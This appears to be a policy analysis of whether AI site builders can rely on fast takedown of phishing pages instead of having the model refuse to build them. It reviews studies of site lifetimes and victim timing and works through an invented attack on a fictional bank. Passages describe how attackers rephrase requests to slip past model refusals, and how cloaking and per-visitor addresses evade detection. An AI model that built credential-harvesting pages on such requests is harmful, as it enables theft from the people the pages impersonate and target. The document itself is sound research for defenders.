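# Can fast takedown of phishing sites replace refusal by the AI that builds them?

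## The question, and the points at which a site builder can act

Phishing is online fraud in which an attacker poses as an organisation the victim trusts, such as a bank, and asks for a password, card number or other secret. It usually relies on a phishing site, a web page that imitates the organisation and sends the attacker whatever visitors type into it. Visitors reach the page through a lure, a message that links to it. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) follows a year of such attacks on the customers of one large financial company. It distinguishes large-scale phishing, which makes money through volume, from spearphishing, in which attackers target particular high-value people.

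Attackers used to need either some skill in web development or a phishing kit to put up a convincing page. A kit is a ready-made package of files for setting up a phishing site, and using one takes no technical knowledge. According to Oest and colleagues, many kits include tools for breaking into other people's web servers, so the attacker doesn't even have to pay for hosting. Kit sellers have since adopted AI too. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) describes one such product, BlueKit.

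An AI site builder offers another route. It generates a working website from a written request and also hosts it, which means keeping the site on its own servers and delivering it to visitors. Lovable, Replit and OpenAI's ChatGPT Sites work this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Spot Uptick in Use of Vercel for Phishing Campaigns* reports that the security company Cofense likened the AI builder of another host, Vercel, to a whole phishing kit behind a few text prompts. Criminals have used these services, as Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* documents for Lovable. A company that writes and hosts pages can refuse to write phishing pages, or it can write what users ask for and remove whatever turns out to be phishing. Could the second policy replace the first if the company were fast enough?

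### One attack, from request to theft

The following attack and the bank in it are invented, but the events occur in the order that Oest and colleagues give for a typical attack.

Suppose that at 9:00 on a Tuesday, an attacker with a new account at an AI site builder asks for a sign-in page for Northmere Bank. The attacker attaches a screenshot of the real page and asks for the form to save every entry. The builder writes the code and shows a preview, then enlarges the logo and adds a line about a suspended card when the attacker asks. The page is not public yet. According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, a new ChatGPT site stays private until its owner changes the access setting. A Lovable project gets a public address only when the user publishes it, though the user can share a preview link, which expires after seven days by default.

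A phishing page cannot steal anything just by looking right. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing pages written by 14 language models and counted a page as functional only if it took in what the victim typed, code on a server processed it, and the result reached a place where the attacker could collect it. An AI site builder can supply the server as well as the page. Each site on ChatGPT Sites, for instance, can have its own database of up to 10 GB.

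At 10:00 the attacker publishes the page, and at 10:30 sends the lure to thousands of email addresses. The link in the lure probably takes victims through one or more redirecting addresses before they reach the page. Among the reported phishing emails that Oest and colleagues could match to a site, only 3.99% contained the address of the final page. The first customer arrives at 10:36 and types in a password. This is quick, since the average victim in the same study loaded 2.43 pages, enough to open the page and submit a form.

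By 11:15 the attacker is inside the first accounts and moving money. Oest and colleagues found that the earliest fraudulent transactions came less than an hour after the victim's visit, although the average delay was 5.19 days. After hearing from worried customers, the bank reports the address to the builder at 13:00, and the builder takes the site down at 14:00. Customers who follow the emailed link after that find an error page. The attacker still has every password typed before 14:00, and only the bank can make those passwords useless, by resetting them or locking the accounts.

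The takedown took one hour counting from the report, nearly three and a half hours from the first victim, and four hours from publication. A takedown time is therefore not very informative unless its starting point is stated.

### The five points of action

The builder could have stepped in at five points along this sequence, with different evidence in front of it each time.

The earliest point is account screening, which happens before there is any request to judge. The builder has only what sign-up reveals: an email address, perhaps a phone number or payment card, the network the user connects from, and whether many similar accounts have just appeared. According to *Stopping fraudsters at signup*, a customer story from Stytch, which sells such screening, Replit's anti-abuse engineers found that its free computing resources attracted everything from cryptocurrency mining to phishing. They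 concluded that sign-up was the most effective place to stop this abuse and focused their effort there. By contrast, Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, described a popular builder that published sites without any email or phone verification. Screening works best against attackers who open accounts in bulk, because a careful attacker who opens one account with a fresh email address looks much like a legitimate new customer.

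The next point is refusal, where the model or the platform declines to produce the requested page or code. At this point the builder can read the request, any attached files and the rest of the conversation, but it can judge intent only from what the user reveals. A contractor working for Northmere Bank might type the same sentence as the attacker, and a more careful attacker would ask for a plain sign-in page and add the logo later.

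Refusal can rest on the model's own judgement or on a separate filter. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* draws this distinction for artifacts, the web pages that Anthropic's model Claude builds. Anthropic's *Share artifacts* describes them as private until the user shares them. The bans on impersonation and on forms that collect credentials are instructions to the model, and no server-side check enforces them. Pluto Security reports that they hold up well in practice, and better on more capable models, but that a rule of this kind "has a success rate rather than a guarantee". A separate filter also makes mistakes, but it runs regardless of what the model has concluded or how the user has argued. Lovable has such a filter. According to Andriushchenko (2025), in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security*, the company checks every piece of content against more than a dozen policies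 of its own and blocks what it flags as phishing or impersonation.

A pre-publication check scans the finished project before it goes live. The builder has better evidence at this point than it had from the prompt, because it has all the pages, the code behind the form, and the destination of the data. Proofpoint found a site on Lovable that imitated UPS, asked for card details and posted them to a Telegram channel. That combination leaves little doubt that the site is for phishing, whatever the original prompt looked like.

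Some scans that run at publication do not check for phishing. Lovable's publishing dialog starts a quick security scan, which Lovable says covers areas such as database access rules, software dependencies and linked connectors. The security checks described in Replit's *After you publish* look for unsafe dependencies and exposed secrets. These scans protect site owners from their own mistakes, and a well-made phishing site would pass them. A phishing check also has to run again at every update, or an attacker could publish a harmless page and add a bank's logo later.

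Once the site is public, the builder can try to detect phishing using new evidence, including how many people visit, where they come from, what they submit, and what outsiders report. Lovable told Proofpoint that it had introduced automated daily scans of published projects in July 2025. The Northmere page, which was up for four hours, could appear and disappear between two such scans. Guardio, a security company, later began scanning Lovable sites as they are published, so that Lovable could remove bad ones before anybody visits. This falls between a pre-publication check and live detection, and how much it prevents depends on whether the scan finishes before the lure goes out.

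Attackers try to evade detection by cloaking, which means showing harmless content to scanners and the phishing page to intended victims. The site sorts visitors by network address, location, browser or similar traits. Oest and colleagues called cloaking the norm among modern phishing sites. Unlike an outside scanner, a builder holds the site's code and can inspect the sorting rules directly. It loses this advantage when the page it hosts only forwards visitors to a phishing page on another server, because it never holds the phishing page itself. Many of the Lovable pages in Proofpoint's account worked this way, showing a CAPTCHA (a small puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors) and then forwarding whoever solved it.

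Takedown, the last of the five, makes a live site unreachable. The host, the domain registrar or another party with control can do it. An AI site builder can act without persuading anyone else because the site is on its own service. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right in its *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026) to remove a site at any time and for any reason. A takedown often starts with a report from outside. People using Lovable's *Phishing/Fraud Report* are asked for the fraudulent address, a description and evidence such as screenshots, and Lovable promises action within 24 hours for confirmed violations. OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* describes a similar way to report sites, with an appeal for owners who think the company has made a mistake.

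A blocklist is a list of dangerous addresses that browsers use to warn their users. Unlike takedown, it leaves the site up, and it protects only people whose browser checks it. In the year that Oest and colleagues studied, 7.97% of identifiable victim traffic came through Samsung's browser, which to their knowledge had no phishing warnings at the time.

### Ordinary hosts and bare models

An ordinary web host receives finished files from a customer, or from an intruder who has broken into a customer's site, so it never sees the request to build the page and can judge only the files. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, has described a phishing detection system that stores its abuse reports, queues pages for scanning, runs machine-learning classifiers on them and passes inconclusive cases to human investigators. These are all steps in detection and takedown. A host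 can also screen its customers and scan what they upload, but it cannot refuse to write a page, because the page is already finished when it arrives.

A bare model, by contrast, only returns code, in a chat window or through a programming interface. Its operator sees the request and the code but not where the page ends up, which may be a student's homework folder or a server in another country. The operator can screen accounts and refuse requests, but once the model has returned the code, the operator has no site to take down. In *PhishGen*, Ji and colleagues study this situation and deliberately leave out hosting, domain registration and the evasion of takedown to isolate what the models can do.

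Only a service that both builds and hosts sites can choose between refusal and takedown, and it can use evidence from one to improve the other. According to OpenAI, the information in a site on its service can include prompts, conversation context, uploaded files, site code, access settings and logs. A reviewer with a suspicious live page could therefore look up what its owner asked for, which no ordinary host can do. However, OpenAI may not make such checks. Its terms state that running the service does not mean that the company reviews or approves the sites on it, and that OpenAI is not the publisher of what users put there.

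Lovable's users own their code and may host it elsewhere. Lovable has then only generated the code, as a bare model would, and cannot take the page down. Any case for replacing refusal with takedown therefore covers only sites that stay on the platform, and an attacker who knows that takedown is quick has a reason to leave.

### What "substitute" could mean

If a site builder stopped refusing requests for phishing pages and relied on finding and removing the live ones quickly, with its account screening unchanged, would that be an adequate substitute? That depends on what the substitute has to achieve, and there are at least three possible goals.

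The first is harm. Takedown alone would have to prevent as much of it as refusal does. In the Northmere case, takedown at 14:00 protects the customers who would have clicked later, while refusal at 9:00 protects every customer if the attacker gives up. If the attacker has a kit running on another host by noon, refusal has delayed the theft by a couple of hours and perhaps prevented none of it. This is displacement, harm that happens elsewhere because an attacker stopped on one platform moves to another tool or host. It can also undo the benefit of a takedown, since the attacker can put the same page up somewhere else. The comparison therefore depends on the share of victims who arrive before removal and the share of refused attackers who carry on.

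"Substitute" might instead mean that takedown does the same job as refusal with less harm to honest users. The bank's contractor, a trainer who runs phishing drills for a company's staff, and a student copying a famous sign-in page as an exercise all have good reasons to ask for a page that looks like phishing. Refusal stops all three at the first prompt. A builder that relied on takedown would let them work, and a draft that never goes public would harm nobody. But a mistaken takedown does more damage than a mistaken refusal. A refused user loses a few minutes and can rephrase, while the owner of a legitimate shop that is taken down loses customers until somebody reads the appeal. Some honest users would also gain nothing from a switch to takedown. Under Lovable's platform rules, one-to-one copies of known sites that use real names and logos count as malicious, so the student's exercise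 would come down if published.

In the third sense, which is legal, takedown is a substitute for refusal if it satisfies the law. Safe harbours are rules that shield an intermediary from liability, often on condition that it removes unlawful content once it knows of it. They were written with hosts in mind and fit takedown well, but it is less clear that they apply to a page that the intermediary's own model wrote.

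These three tests can give different answers for the same builder. A builder that removes every phishing site within an hour of a report may meet the conditions of a safe harbour, even if most victims entered their passwords before anyone reported the site. Another might prevent just as much harm after it stops refusing, because nearly every attacker it used to refuse used a phishing kit instead, but still have to explain to a court why it wrote the page.

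## How long phishing sites stay online

A takedown protects only people who have not yet visited the phishing site, so its value depends on how long the site would otherwise have stayed up. Researchers usually measure how long sites stay up by taking addresses from a shared list of reported phishing sites and revisiting each one until it stops responding.

### Removal times in 2007

In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) took eight weeks of reports from PhishTank, a list on which volunteers confirm suspected phishing sites, and tested every site twice an hour. They also checked whether each page had changed, because phishing pages are sometimes replaced by generic advertising, which a simpler test would count as a live site. The 1,695 ordinary phishing sites in their sample stayed up for a mean of 61.69 hours after being reported, with a median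 of 19.52 hours. Within a day, 57% were gone, but the longest-lived site lasted more than seventeen weeks.

These lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. With time in hours, Moore and Clayton estimated the curve's centre as μ = 3.01 and its spread as σ = 1.47. The median lifetime is e^μ, about 20 hours, and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), about 60 hours, so a wider spread raises the mean without changing the median.

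A lognormal pattern typically appears when many independent factors multiply together, and Moore and Clayton's explanation is similar. Somebody has to detect a site before it comes down, and the time to remove it depends partly on whether the host has dealt with phishing before and whether the bank has contacts with the police in the right country. A report in a language that the host's staff can't read might double the delay, and a neglected abuse mailbox might triple it again. An AI site builder avoids several of these delays because it controls the hosting, but somebody still has to find the site.

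Removal times also differed by brand. Imitations of Capital One, NatWest and Flagstar Bank lasted around 12 hours on average, while those of Egg, TCF Bank, eGold and Citibank lasted more than four days. Moore and Clayton warn that the attackers' choice of host accounts for part of this gap, and that a few long-lived sites can distort the average for a bank that attackers rarely imitate.

Among five providers of free web space, the median lifetime of a phishing site ranged from 6.88 hours at Yahoo to 38.16 hours at by.ru. Yahoo was faster than its median indicates, because about half of its phishing sites were gone before PhishTank listed them, and the study excluded those sites. At all five providers, the mean lifetime was shorter than for the ordinary phishing sites in the main sample. Moore and Clayton suggest that a host can cut off a free account at the first sign of trouble but has to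 be more careful with a paying customer. Hosts also seem to get faster with experience. Phishing sites first appeared on the free host alice.it in April 2007, and nobody removed any of them until early May, after which new ones came down much more quickly.

Attackers can keep a phishing site online longer by spreading it over many machines, a protection that a page on an AI site builder lacks. The rock-phish gang, for example, ran its fake bank sites through a changing pool of hacked computers, and its domains stayed online for a median of 55.14 hours.

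### Half-hourly checks of 286,237 addresses

In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Over five months they collected 286,237 addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body whose feed combines reports from security companies, banks and internet providers. An automated browser was scheduled to visit each address every 30 minutes and save a screenshot, the page's code and any error. A site counted as down after three failures in a row.

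Half of the sites were down within 5.46 hours of being listed. The mean was 54.04 hours, and the longest-lasting site, which imitated Microsoft, stayed up for 38.43 days.

A simple example shows how the median and mean can differ so much. Suppose nine sites last 5 hours each and a tenth lasts 500 hours. The median is 5 hours, because it depends only on the sites in the middle of the ranking. The mean is 54.5 hours, and the tenth site accounts for 50 of them. If the host removes the nine short-lived sites twice as fast, the median halves but the mean falls only to 52.25 hours. If it halves the life of the tenth site instead, the median stays at 5 hours and the mean falls to 29.5. A host could therefore report a low median while a few phishing sites stay up for weeks.

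Lee and colleagues' real figures follow the same pattern. They describe the longer-lived half of the sites separately for five brands, so one can work out roughly when three-quarters and 95% of the sites were down:

| Imitated brand | Addresses | Half down by | Three-quarters down by | 95% down by | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 77,525 | 8.7 h | 29.9 h | 304 h | 56.6 h |
| USPS | 32,089 | 1.8 h | 7.0 h | 320 h | 44.1 h |
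| AT&T | 9,811 | 9.4 h | 24.7 h | 250 h | 41.2 h |
| Instagram | 4,746 | 12.6 h | 32.2 h | 296 h | 54.1 h |
| DHL | 3,633 | 1.9 h | 18.6 h | 351 h | 62.0 h |

Three-quarters of the fake USPS sites were down within about 7 hours, but one in twenty lasted more than 13 days. The longer-lived half of the sites accounted for about 98% of the total time online. The harm done by the long-lived sites depends on whether victims keep visiting them.

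Lee and colleagues take the short medians for delivery companies as a sign of fast, aggressive attacks. That is plausible, but the medians would also be short if those companies reported sites faster or if these attackers preferred hosts that take sites down quickly.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that changing the page helps a site survive. Sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median life of about 17 days, against 1.93 hours for sites with a single change. But those sites may well have changed more often because they stayed up longer. With one check every half hour, a site has to stay up for about 50 hours before 100 changes can be recorded.

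Compared with 2007, the median is almost three-quarters lower, while the mean is only about an eighth lower. The two studies used different lists, and Moore and Clayton merged addresses that belonged to the same site, so the true size of the change is uncertain. Still, the figures roughly fit a pattern in which easy cases now end much sooner and hard ones end hardly any sooner.

The newer study's mean is less reliable than its other headline figure. At one check every half hour, a mean life of 54 hours implies about 108 checks per site, but Lee and colleagues report an average of 9.58. Perhaps their browser visited long-lived sites less often than scheduled. The mean may also be too low. For seven of the ten brands listed, the longest-lived site lasted between 30 and 31.4 days, which suggests that the study limited how long it followed most sites.

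Another of their comparisons should be disregarded because its figures don't match the reported overall mean of 54 hours. It divides the sample by whether a site was listed by Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist that Chrome and several other browsers use for their warnings. The 18.41% of sites on the blocklist lasted 55.89 hours on average and the rest 35.96 hours, which gives an overall mean of about 40 hours.

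### When the clock starts and stops

Lee and colleagues measure a phishing site's lifetime from when the APWG feed lists its address, so their figures leave out any time the site was online before that. If the feed had listed the Northmere Bank page when the bank reported it, the study would have recorded a lifetime of one hour, although the page was online for four.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge this gap but call it minimal, citing Oest and colleagues' year-long study of one company's customers. That is hard to accept, because much of the victim traffic in that study came before anyone had detected the site. Moore and Clayton also start timing late, when PhishTank receives the report, which makes sites appear shorter-lived. But they exclude sites that were already offline when the report arrived, which raises the average lifetime by removing the fastest takedowns from the sample.

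It is also hard to tell who took a site offline, because an outside observer sees only an error message, which rarely shows who caused it. Lee and colleagues sorted the errors for 90,356 phishing domains that imitated ten major brands. In 67% of cases the address no longer led to any server, in 27% the server answered but the page was gone, and in 5% the server took too long to respond. The first kind of error occurs when a registrar suspends a domain, but also when an attacker deletes the domain's settings. Either the host or the attacker may have deleted a missing page. Lee and colleagues mention removal by attackers as one cause but don't estimate how common it is.

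Defenders therefore cannot take full credit for the 5.46-hour median. An attacker who sends every lure in one morning has little reason to keep the page up until the evening, and a page the attacker abandons after three hours looks the same as one a host removes after three hours. Cloaking could also make a live site appear to be down, if the site recognised the researchers' browser and returned errors to it while still showing victims the form. Lee and colleagues used software that disguises an automated browser to reduce this risk. An AI site builder could avoid most of this uncertainty, because its records should show when a page went live and whether the company or the user took it down.

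Some sites also come back. In the same study, 42% of sites failed at least one check, so treating the first failure as the end would have made many lifetimes look too short. Even after three failures in a row, 9,164 addresses (3.2%) started responding again. This figure leaves out pages that attackers repost at a new address, which the study counts as new sites with their own, perhaps short, lifetimes.

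### Figures from takedown services

An organisation that requests takedowns can at least record when it found a site and when it asked for removal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has had a takedown service since 2017, run by the security company Netcraft. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence*, the fifth-year report on the programme, shows that phishing campaigns imitating the UK government stayed available for a median of 14.3 hours and a mean of 139.5 hours in 2021, compared with 21.2 and 177.3 hours in 2020. Even with this service in place, a quarter of the 2021 campaigns lasted longer than 59.8 hours, while another quarter were down within 2 hours.

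As in 2007, the time a phishing site stayed online varied widely with the brand it imitated and the company that hosted it. The median was about one hour for pages that imitated the 2021 census and 154 hours for those that imitated TV Licensing, which collects the UK's television fee. Among the ten hosts with the most government-themed phishing, the median ranged from 7 hours at Newfold Digital to 493 hours at Google, although Google hosted only 2.5% of the campaigns.

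Namecheap is the clearest case of a host shortening its own removal time. In January 2021 it hosted nearly 70% of the phishing that imitated the UK government. Late that month, NCSC showed the company how long its removals were taking. Namecheap, which was already revising how it handled abuse, agreed to help and set up a route for urgent reports. Its median removal time fell from 66 hours to less than 2 hours by April. Over the rest of the year attackers moved to a wider range of hosts, and NCSC speculates that faster removal had made Namecheap much less valuable to them. If so, some of the benefit came from phishing moving to other hosts. The case also shows that a host can cut its removal times by a factor of more than 30 within a few months, without any new way of preventing phishing pages from appearing.

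Later official figures are less detailed. For 2022, NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year* gives a median of 56.29 hours for phishing and four other kinds of attack combined, including fake shops, so it does not measure phishing alone. When the public reported malicious addresses, the service had them removed within 6 hours on average.

More recent claims are much more impressive. The UK's security minister, Jarvis (2025), in *Minister calls on business leaders to act now against cyber risks*, credited the service with removing more than 1.2 million phishing campaigns, half of them within an hour of detection. That total probably includes much besides phishing. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) gives the same figure for takedowns in general during a year of the company's work with the NCSC, and in 2021 phishing pages made up only about 54,000 of the 2.7 million campaigns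 the service removed. Netcraft also reports that more than 50% of phishing addresses were removed within an hour, but this is not independent confirmation of Jarvis's figure, because Netcraft does the removals. Neither source reports how long the rest took to remove, and Jarvis's figure excludes the time before detection.

Netcraft also sells takedowns to private companies. Its *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* advertises a median of 33 minutes for phishing, against an "industry average" of 24 hours. Netcraft has an interest in the result, and the comparison may be between a median and a mean. In Lee and colleagues' sample of sites, the mean was ten times the median. Netcraft's preferred measure also counts only the time a site stays up after somebody has found it, so a service that found every site a day late could still report a takedown time of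 33 minutes.

Most of these figures cover hosting of every kind, but an AI site builder usually gives each site its own subdomain on the builder's domain. The Cybercrime Information Center, which compiles reports from several feeds, counted 4,251,720 phishing attacks between May 2025 and April 2026. About one in ten used a subdomain reseller, a service that gives customers addresses under its own domain. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* (2026) reports growth in phishing on free and cheap hosting accounts and attributes it largely to heavier use of such subdomains. Attackers on these accounts benefit from the provider's trusted name and valid security certificate.

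These counts of attacks don't measure how long sites stay online, so they cannot show whether builders remove phishing faster than other hosts. Moore and Clayton's results for free web space suggest that they could, but those results are from 2007, and the slowest of the five providers had a median lifetime more than five times that of the fastest. Lovable promises to act on confirmed violations within 24 hours, but this is a target rather than a measured removal time. A site that stayed up until that deadline would outlast more than half of the sites that Lee and colleagues followed.

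## How much harm is done before a site is removed

How long a phishing site stays online is a poor guide to the harm it does, because victims don't arrive at a steady rate. If they all visit on the first morning, a takedown that evening protects no more people than one a month later. Estimating how much harm a takedown prevents requires a record of when victims visit, which checking whether the page still loads doesn't provide.

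### A year of victims at one company

Oest and colleagues obtained such a record from the company whose customers the attackers targeted. Many phishing pages load images, fonts or scripts directly from the company they imitate, and some send victims to its real site after taking their details. In both cases, the victim's browser contacts the company's servers and usually sends them the address of the phishing page. The company can therefore log visits to a phishing page hosted elsewhere. If the browser holds a cookie from an earlier visit to the real site, the company can identify which customer is at risk.

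Between October 2018 and September 2019, this method recorded 19.4 million events on 404,628 phishing addresses. Automated crawlers caused about a fifth of these events. Another 4.8 million, about a quarter, came from browsers the company could link to a known customer. This figure counts visits, and one person could make several, although the paper's abstract calls them 4.8 million victims. The paper does not give the number of people.

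The method misses any phishing page that loads nothing from the real site and never sends victims there. Oest and colleagues compared their data with two lists of known phishing sites and estimated that they could detect 39.1% of the hostnames used against the company. The method could easily miss an AI-built page with its own copy of the logo.

The timeline includes only customers whose accounts an attacker later entered or used for a fraudulent transaction, so nearly everyone in it had fallen for the page. Its times are measured from detection, the moment an address first appeared on either list. On average, someone, probably the attacker, tested the page 9 hours and 42 minutes before detection, the first victim came 8 hours and 44 minutes before detection, and the last came 12 hours and 26 minutes after it, about 21 hours after the first.

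By that timetable, the Northmere page, which caught its first customer at 10:36 on Tuesday, would have gone undetected until 19:20 and caught its last victim at 7:46 on Wednesday. The invented bank reported the page at 13:00, more than six hours earlier. Waiting for the public to complain would have been too slow, because the first report from a recipient came on average 9.62 hours after the first email.

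By the time of detection, 62.73% of the victims had already visited. The paper elsewhere gives the share who visited after detection as 37.73%. The two figures add up to slightly more than 100%, so one is probably wrong. With either figure, if every host had removed every page at the moment of detection, more than three in five victims would still have reached it while it could steal their passwords. A builder can improve on that only by finding the page before it appears on the outside lists.

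Browser warnings also protect some of the people who arrive after detection. Oest and colleagues estimated how many by comparing the share of victims who used browsers with built-in warnings after detection with the share just before it. The relative success of the attacks in those browsers fell to 71.51% one hour after detection and 43.55% after two hours. From about the seventh hour, it stayed below 10%. Takedown therefore adds most in the first few hours after detection, while the warnings are still spreading. Later, it mainly helps people whose browsers give no warning and anyone who visits a page the blocklists have missed.

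### Victims who arrive late

An average of 21 hours might suggest that removing a site after a day or two is a waste of effort. Softpedia (2010) reported that the security company Trusteer found that half of a phishing attack's victims fall for it in the first hour, which Trusteer called the "golden hour". More than 80% fall for it within five hours and 90% within ten. According to iTnews' *First hour of a phishing campaign the most effective*, Trusteer's chief technology officer concluded that blocking a site after five to ten hours was almost pointless, and that it was better to stop users from entering their passwords. Trusteer sold secure browsing software, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

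Oest and colleagues' own data count against it. Their 21-hour average is for individual addresses, and they normally looked only at visits within a week before or after an address appeared on a list, which limits the influence of very long attacks. When they grouped addresses that shared a domain, the average time from first to last victim rose to 13.55 days. They also found that, from about a day after detection, visits by victims again grew faster than the number of phishing emails sent, evidently because people were still opening old messages and following the links.

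A honeypot, a server set up to attract attackers, can show what happens when nobody takes a phishing site down. Han, Kheir and Balzarotti, in *PhishEye* (2016), let attackers break into one and install phishing kits, which stayed online for the whole study. To protect victims, the researchers' software replaced whatever victims typed with random data before it left their browsers. It let the attackers' own tests work normally so that the attackers wouldn't become suspicious.

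Over five months, attackers installed 474 working phishing kits, 127 of which drew 2,468 victims. The first victims arrived on average two days after installation. By the tenth day, 95% of the victims had visited, though the pages were still up. Most attacks therefore stopped drawing victims without a takedown, partly because attackers moved on and partly because blocklists flagged the pages. But for 62% of the kits, the blocklist warning came only after three-quarters of the victims had visited. For another 27%, it came before a quarter had.

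These timings look much slower than those of Oest and colleagues partly because they are measured from an earlier point, installation, and the attacker may not send any lures for a day or more after that. Han and colleagues also define "victim" more loosely, as any visitor they could not identify as an attacker, a crawler or a researcher. Only 215 of these 2,468 visitors (9%) submitted anything.

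Many researchers and security companies visit a phishing page as soon as it appears on a public blocklist. A study has to filter out their visits aggressively, or it will overstate the harm done after detection. Oest and colleagues avoid most of this problem by restricting their timeline to accounts that attackers later misused.

One of the four busiest kits on the honeypot had two waves of victims. The first came within 24 hours and the second after about 70 hours, probably because the attacker sent a new batch of lures. A takedown on the second day would have come too late for the first wave but before the second.

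Repeat mailings of this kind were common enough in 2008 to make late removal worthwhile. In *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, Moore, Clayton and Stern took the phishing sites first reported in the last week of September 2008 and searched a large archive of spam for messages advertising them. Of the ordinary sites still up after a week, 35% were advertised in new spam before they came down. Ordinary sites included pages on free web hosts, the closest equivalent at the time to an AI site builder. The share was 75% for sites hidden behind a changing pool of infected computers, such as those run by the rock-phish gang. The few sites that lasted more than a month were not advertised in any new spam.

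A summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper overstates the paper's result. It applies the 75% figure to all phishing sites alive after a week and says that about 60% of those alive after a month still received spam, which contradicts the paper. The post also repeats the researchers' rough estimate that long-lived sites cause $330 million of harm a year. The researchers said the new evidence made them more confident in this estimate, but the paper's figures give less reason for confidence than the blog's.

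Late removal also prevents only the smaller part of the harm. Moore and colleagues found that 53% of all spam for ordinary phishing sites went out on the first day of the campaign, as did 85% for sites on infected computers. They measured messages rather than victims, but a message cannot catch anyone before it is sent. A host that finds a week-old phishing page should still remove it, though that will usually be too late to protect most of the victims.

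### A few campaigns catch most of the victims

In Oest and colleagues' data, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89.13% of visits by known customers, and the largest 5% for 77.79%. The biggest campaigns differed widely in how long they kept catching people, as these five of the top twenty show:

| Rank | Where the page was hosted | Days from first to last victim | Visits by known customers |
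|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hacked website | 259 | 145,306 |
| 3 | Free subdomain | 56 | 102,601 |
| 4 | Domain registered by the attacker | 4 | 82,636 |
| 10 | Free subdomain | 1 | 49,627 |
| 12 | Free subdomain | 6 | 42,574 |

The largest campaign averaged about 560 visits a day. If those visits were spread fairly evenly, a takedown on the second day would have prevented more than 99% of them. It would have prevented none of the visits to the tenth-largest campaign, which drew all of its nearly 50,000 visits in one day. A host would have had to remove that page within hours of the first lure to prevent half of them.

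Most phishing pages catch hardly anyone. On Han and colleagues' server, 347 of the 474 working kits had no victims. In a third of those 347 cases, nobody came back to the kit after uploading it. The researchers suspect this is because automated programs break into more servers than the attackers running them can use. A host that removed every unvisited page within minutes but missed one large campaign would have a very short median takedown time, even though many people had fallen victim.

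Nearly all the evidence on timing comes from sites on ordinary paid domains, so it may not fully apply to AI site builders, which usually give each site a free subdomain. In the table, 98.58% of the addresses that caught at least one customer were on paid domains, and only 0.79% were on subdomains from free hosts. Yet three of the twenty largest campaigns used free subdomains, and those three produced about 4% of all visits by known customers, roughly five times free subdomains' share of the addresses. Free subdomains have also become more common in phishing since then, judging by the Cybercrime Information Center's recent count.

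Another of Oest and colleagues' results suggests that phishing pages hosted on a site builder could be effective. Addresses that used HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers mark as secure, made up 66.85% of the total but accounted for 85.77% of the customers whose accounts attackers later misused, making them about three times as successful as unencrypted ones. Part of the difference may be because more skilled attackers choose HTTPS, but a mainstream site builder provides it to every user automatically.

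Large campaigns lasted partly because they made reports less useful. Eight of the top twenty sent each visitor to a new address that worked only for that visitor, so anyone who checked a reported address saw nothing suspicious. Han and colleagues found a kit that copied itself into a new, randomly named folder for each visitor. Most people who reported it to PhishTank gave the address of their own copy, which no other victim would visit. Some sites in Oest and colleagues' study showed unwanted visitors a fake notice that the domain had been suspended.

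Oest and colleagues tried reporting several of these large attacks by hand. By the time blocklists had added the addresses, the attackers had moved the page to another path or subdomain, often on the same server. An AI site builder can respond more effectively because it can disable the whole project and every other site on the account, but it loses that advantage if it treats each report as a complaint about one address.

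All of these figures come from a single company's customers, and its brand may attract unusual attackers. The company was the target of 10.6% of the phishing hostnames with a known target on the APWG's list that year. Concentration also appears outside that company's data. In Moore and colleagues' sample from 2008, sites on infected computers made up 3% of the sites but accounted for 68% of the spam. According to ThaiCERT's *Europol and Microsoft Dismantle Tycoon 2FA Phishing Infrastructure* (2026), the phishing kit Tycoon 2FA accounted for 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked by mid-2025 and has at least 96,000 known victims.

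### From stolen password to stolen money

What happens to victims after a takedown depends on how quickly the attacker uses their details and whether someone secures the account first.

In Oest and colleagues' study, 7.42% of the known customers who visited a phishing page later suffered a fraudulent transaction. This is a minimum estimate of the harm, because the company could see only its own accounts, and many victims probably use the same password elsewhere. It also leaves out cases in which the company stepped in before the attacker took any money. Visitors who loaded more pages than average and then returned to the real site were ten times as likely to suffer a fraudulent withdrawal, presumably because they had completed every form.

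The fraudulent transactions came an average of 5.19 days after the visit. They grew steadily in number for two weeks, and about 4% came later. Of the customers who lost money, 63.61% also had their credentials appear in a public dump, an average of 6.92 days after the visit. Criminals usually seem to exploit an account themselves before passing the details on, which exposes the victim to a second round of attackers.

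Those five days are long enough to rescue many accounts after the site is gone. During the study, the researchers told the company about tens of thousands of visits so that it could protect or recover the accounts, and the company then adopted the system permanently. An AI site builder may have even better information. If the phishing page stored its entries in a database on the builder's service, the builder has a list of the people who submitted details and could send it to the bank when it reports the takedown. That list would help a customer who typed in a password at 10:36 more than the removal of the page at 14:00 would.

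Some of the information that phishing sites collect is harder to change than a password. The more elaborate sites that Oest and colleagues examined asked for financial details, identity documents and selfies, which a criminal can use to open accounts at other companies.

Attackers also tend to enter an account well before they take money from it. *Agari Gave Phishing Actors Credentials to See What They Do* (Toulas, 2021) describes an experiment in which the security company Agari submitted working credentials for its own accounts to more than 8,000 phishing sites. Attackers accessed 18% of the accounts within an hour, half within 12 hours and 91% within a week. Access to an email account may be all an attacker needs to read private messages or send convincing phishing emails to the victim's colleagues, so the victim may be harmed even if the first fraudulent payment is several days away.

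### Theft of login sessions

There is even less time to protect the victim when the attacker steals a login session. As Microsoft's *From cookie theft to BEC* (2022) explains, a website gives the browser a session cookie after the user logs in, so that they don't have to log in again on every page. Anyone with a copy of that cookie is logged in too.

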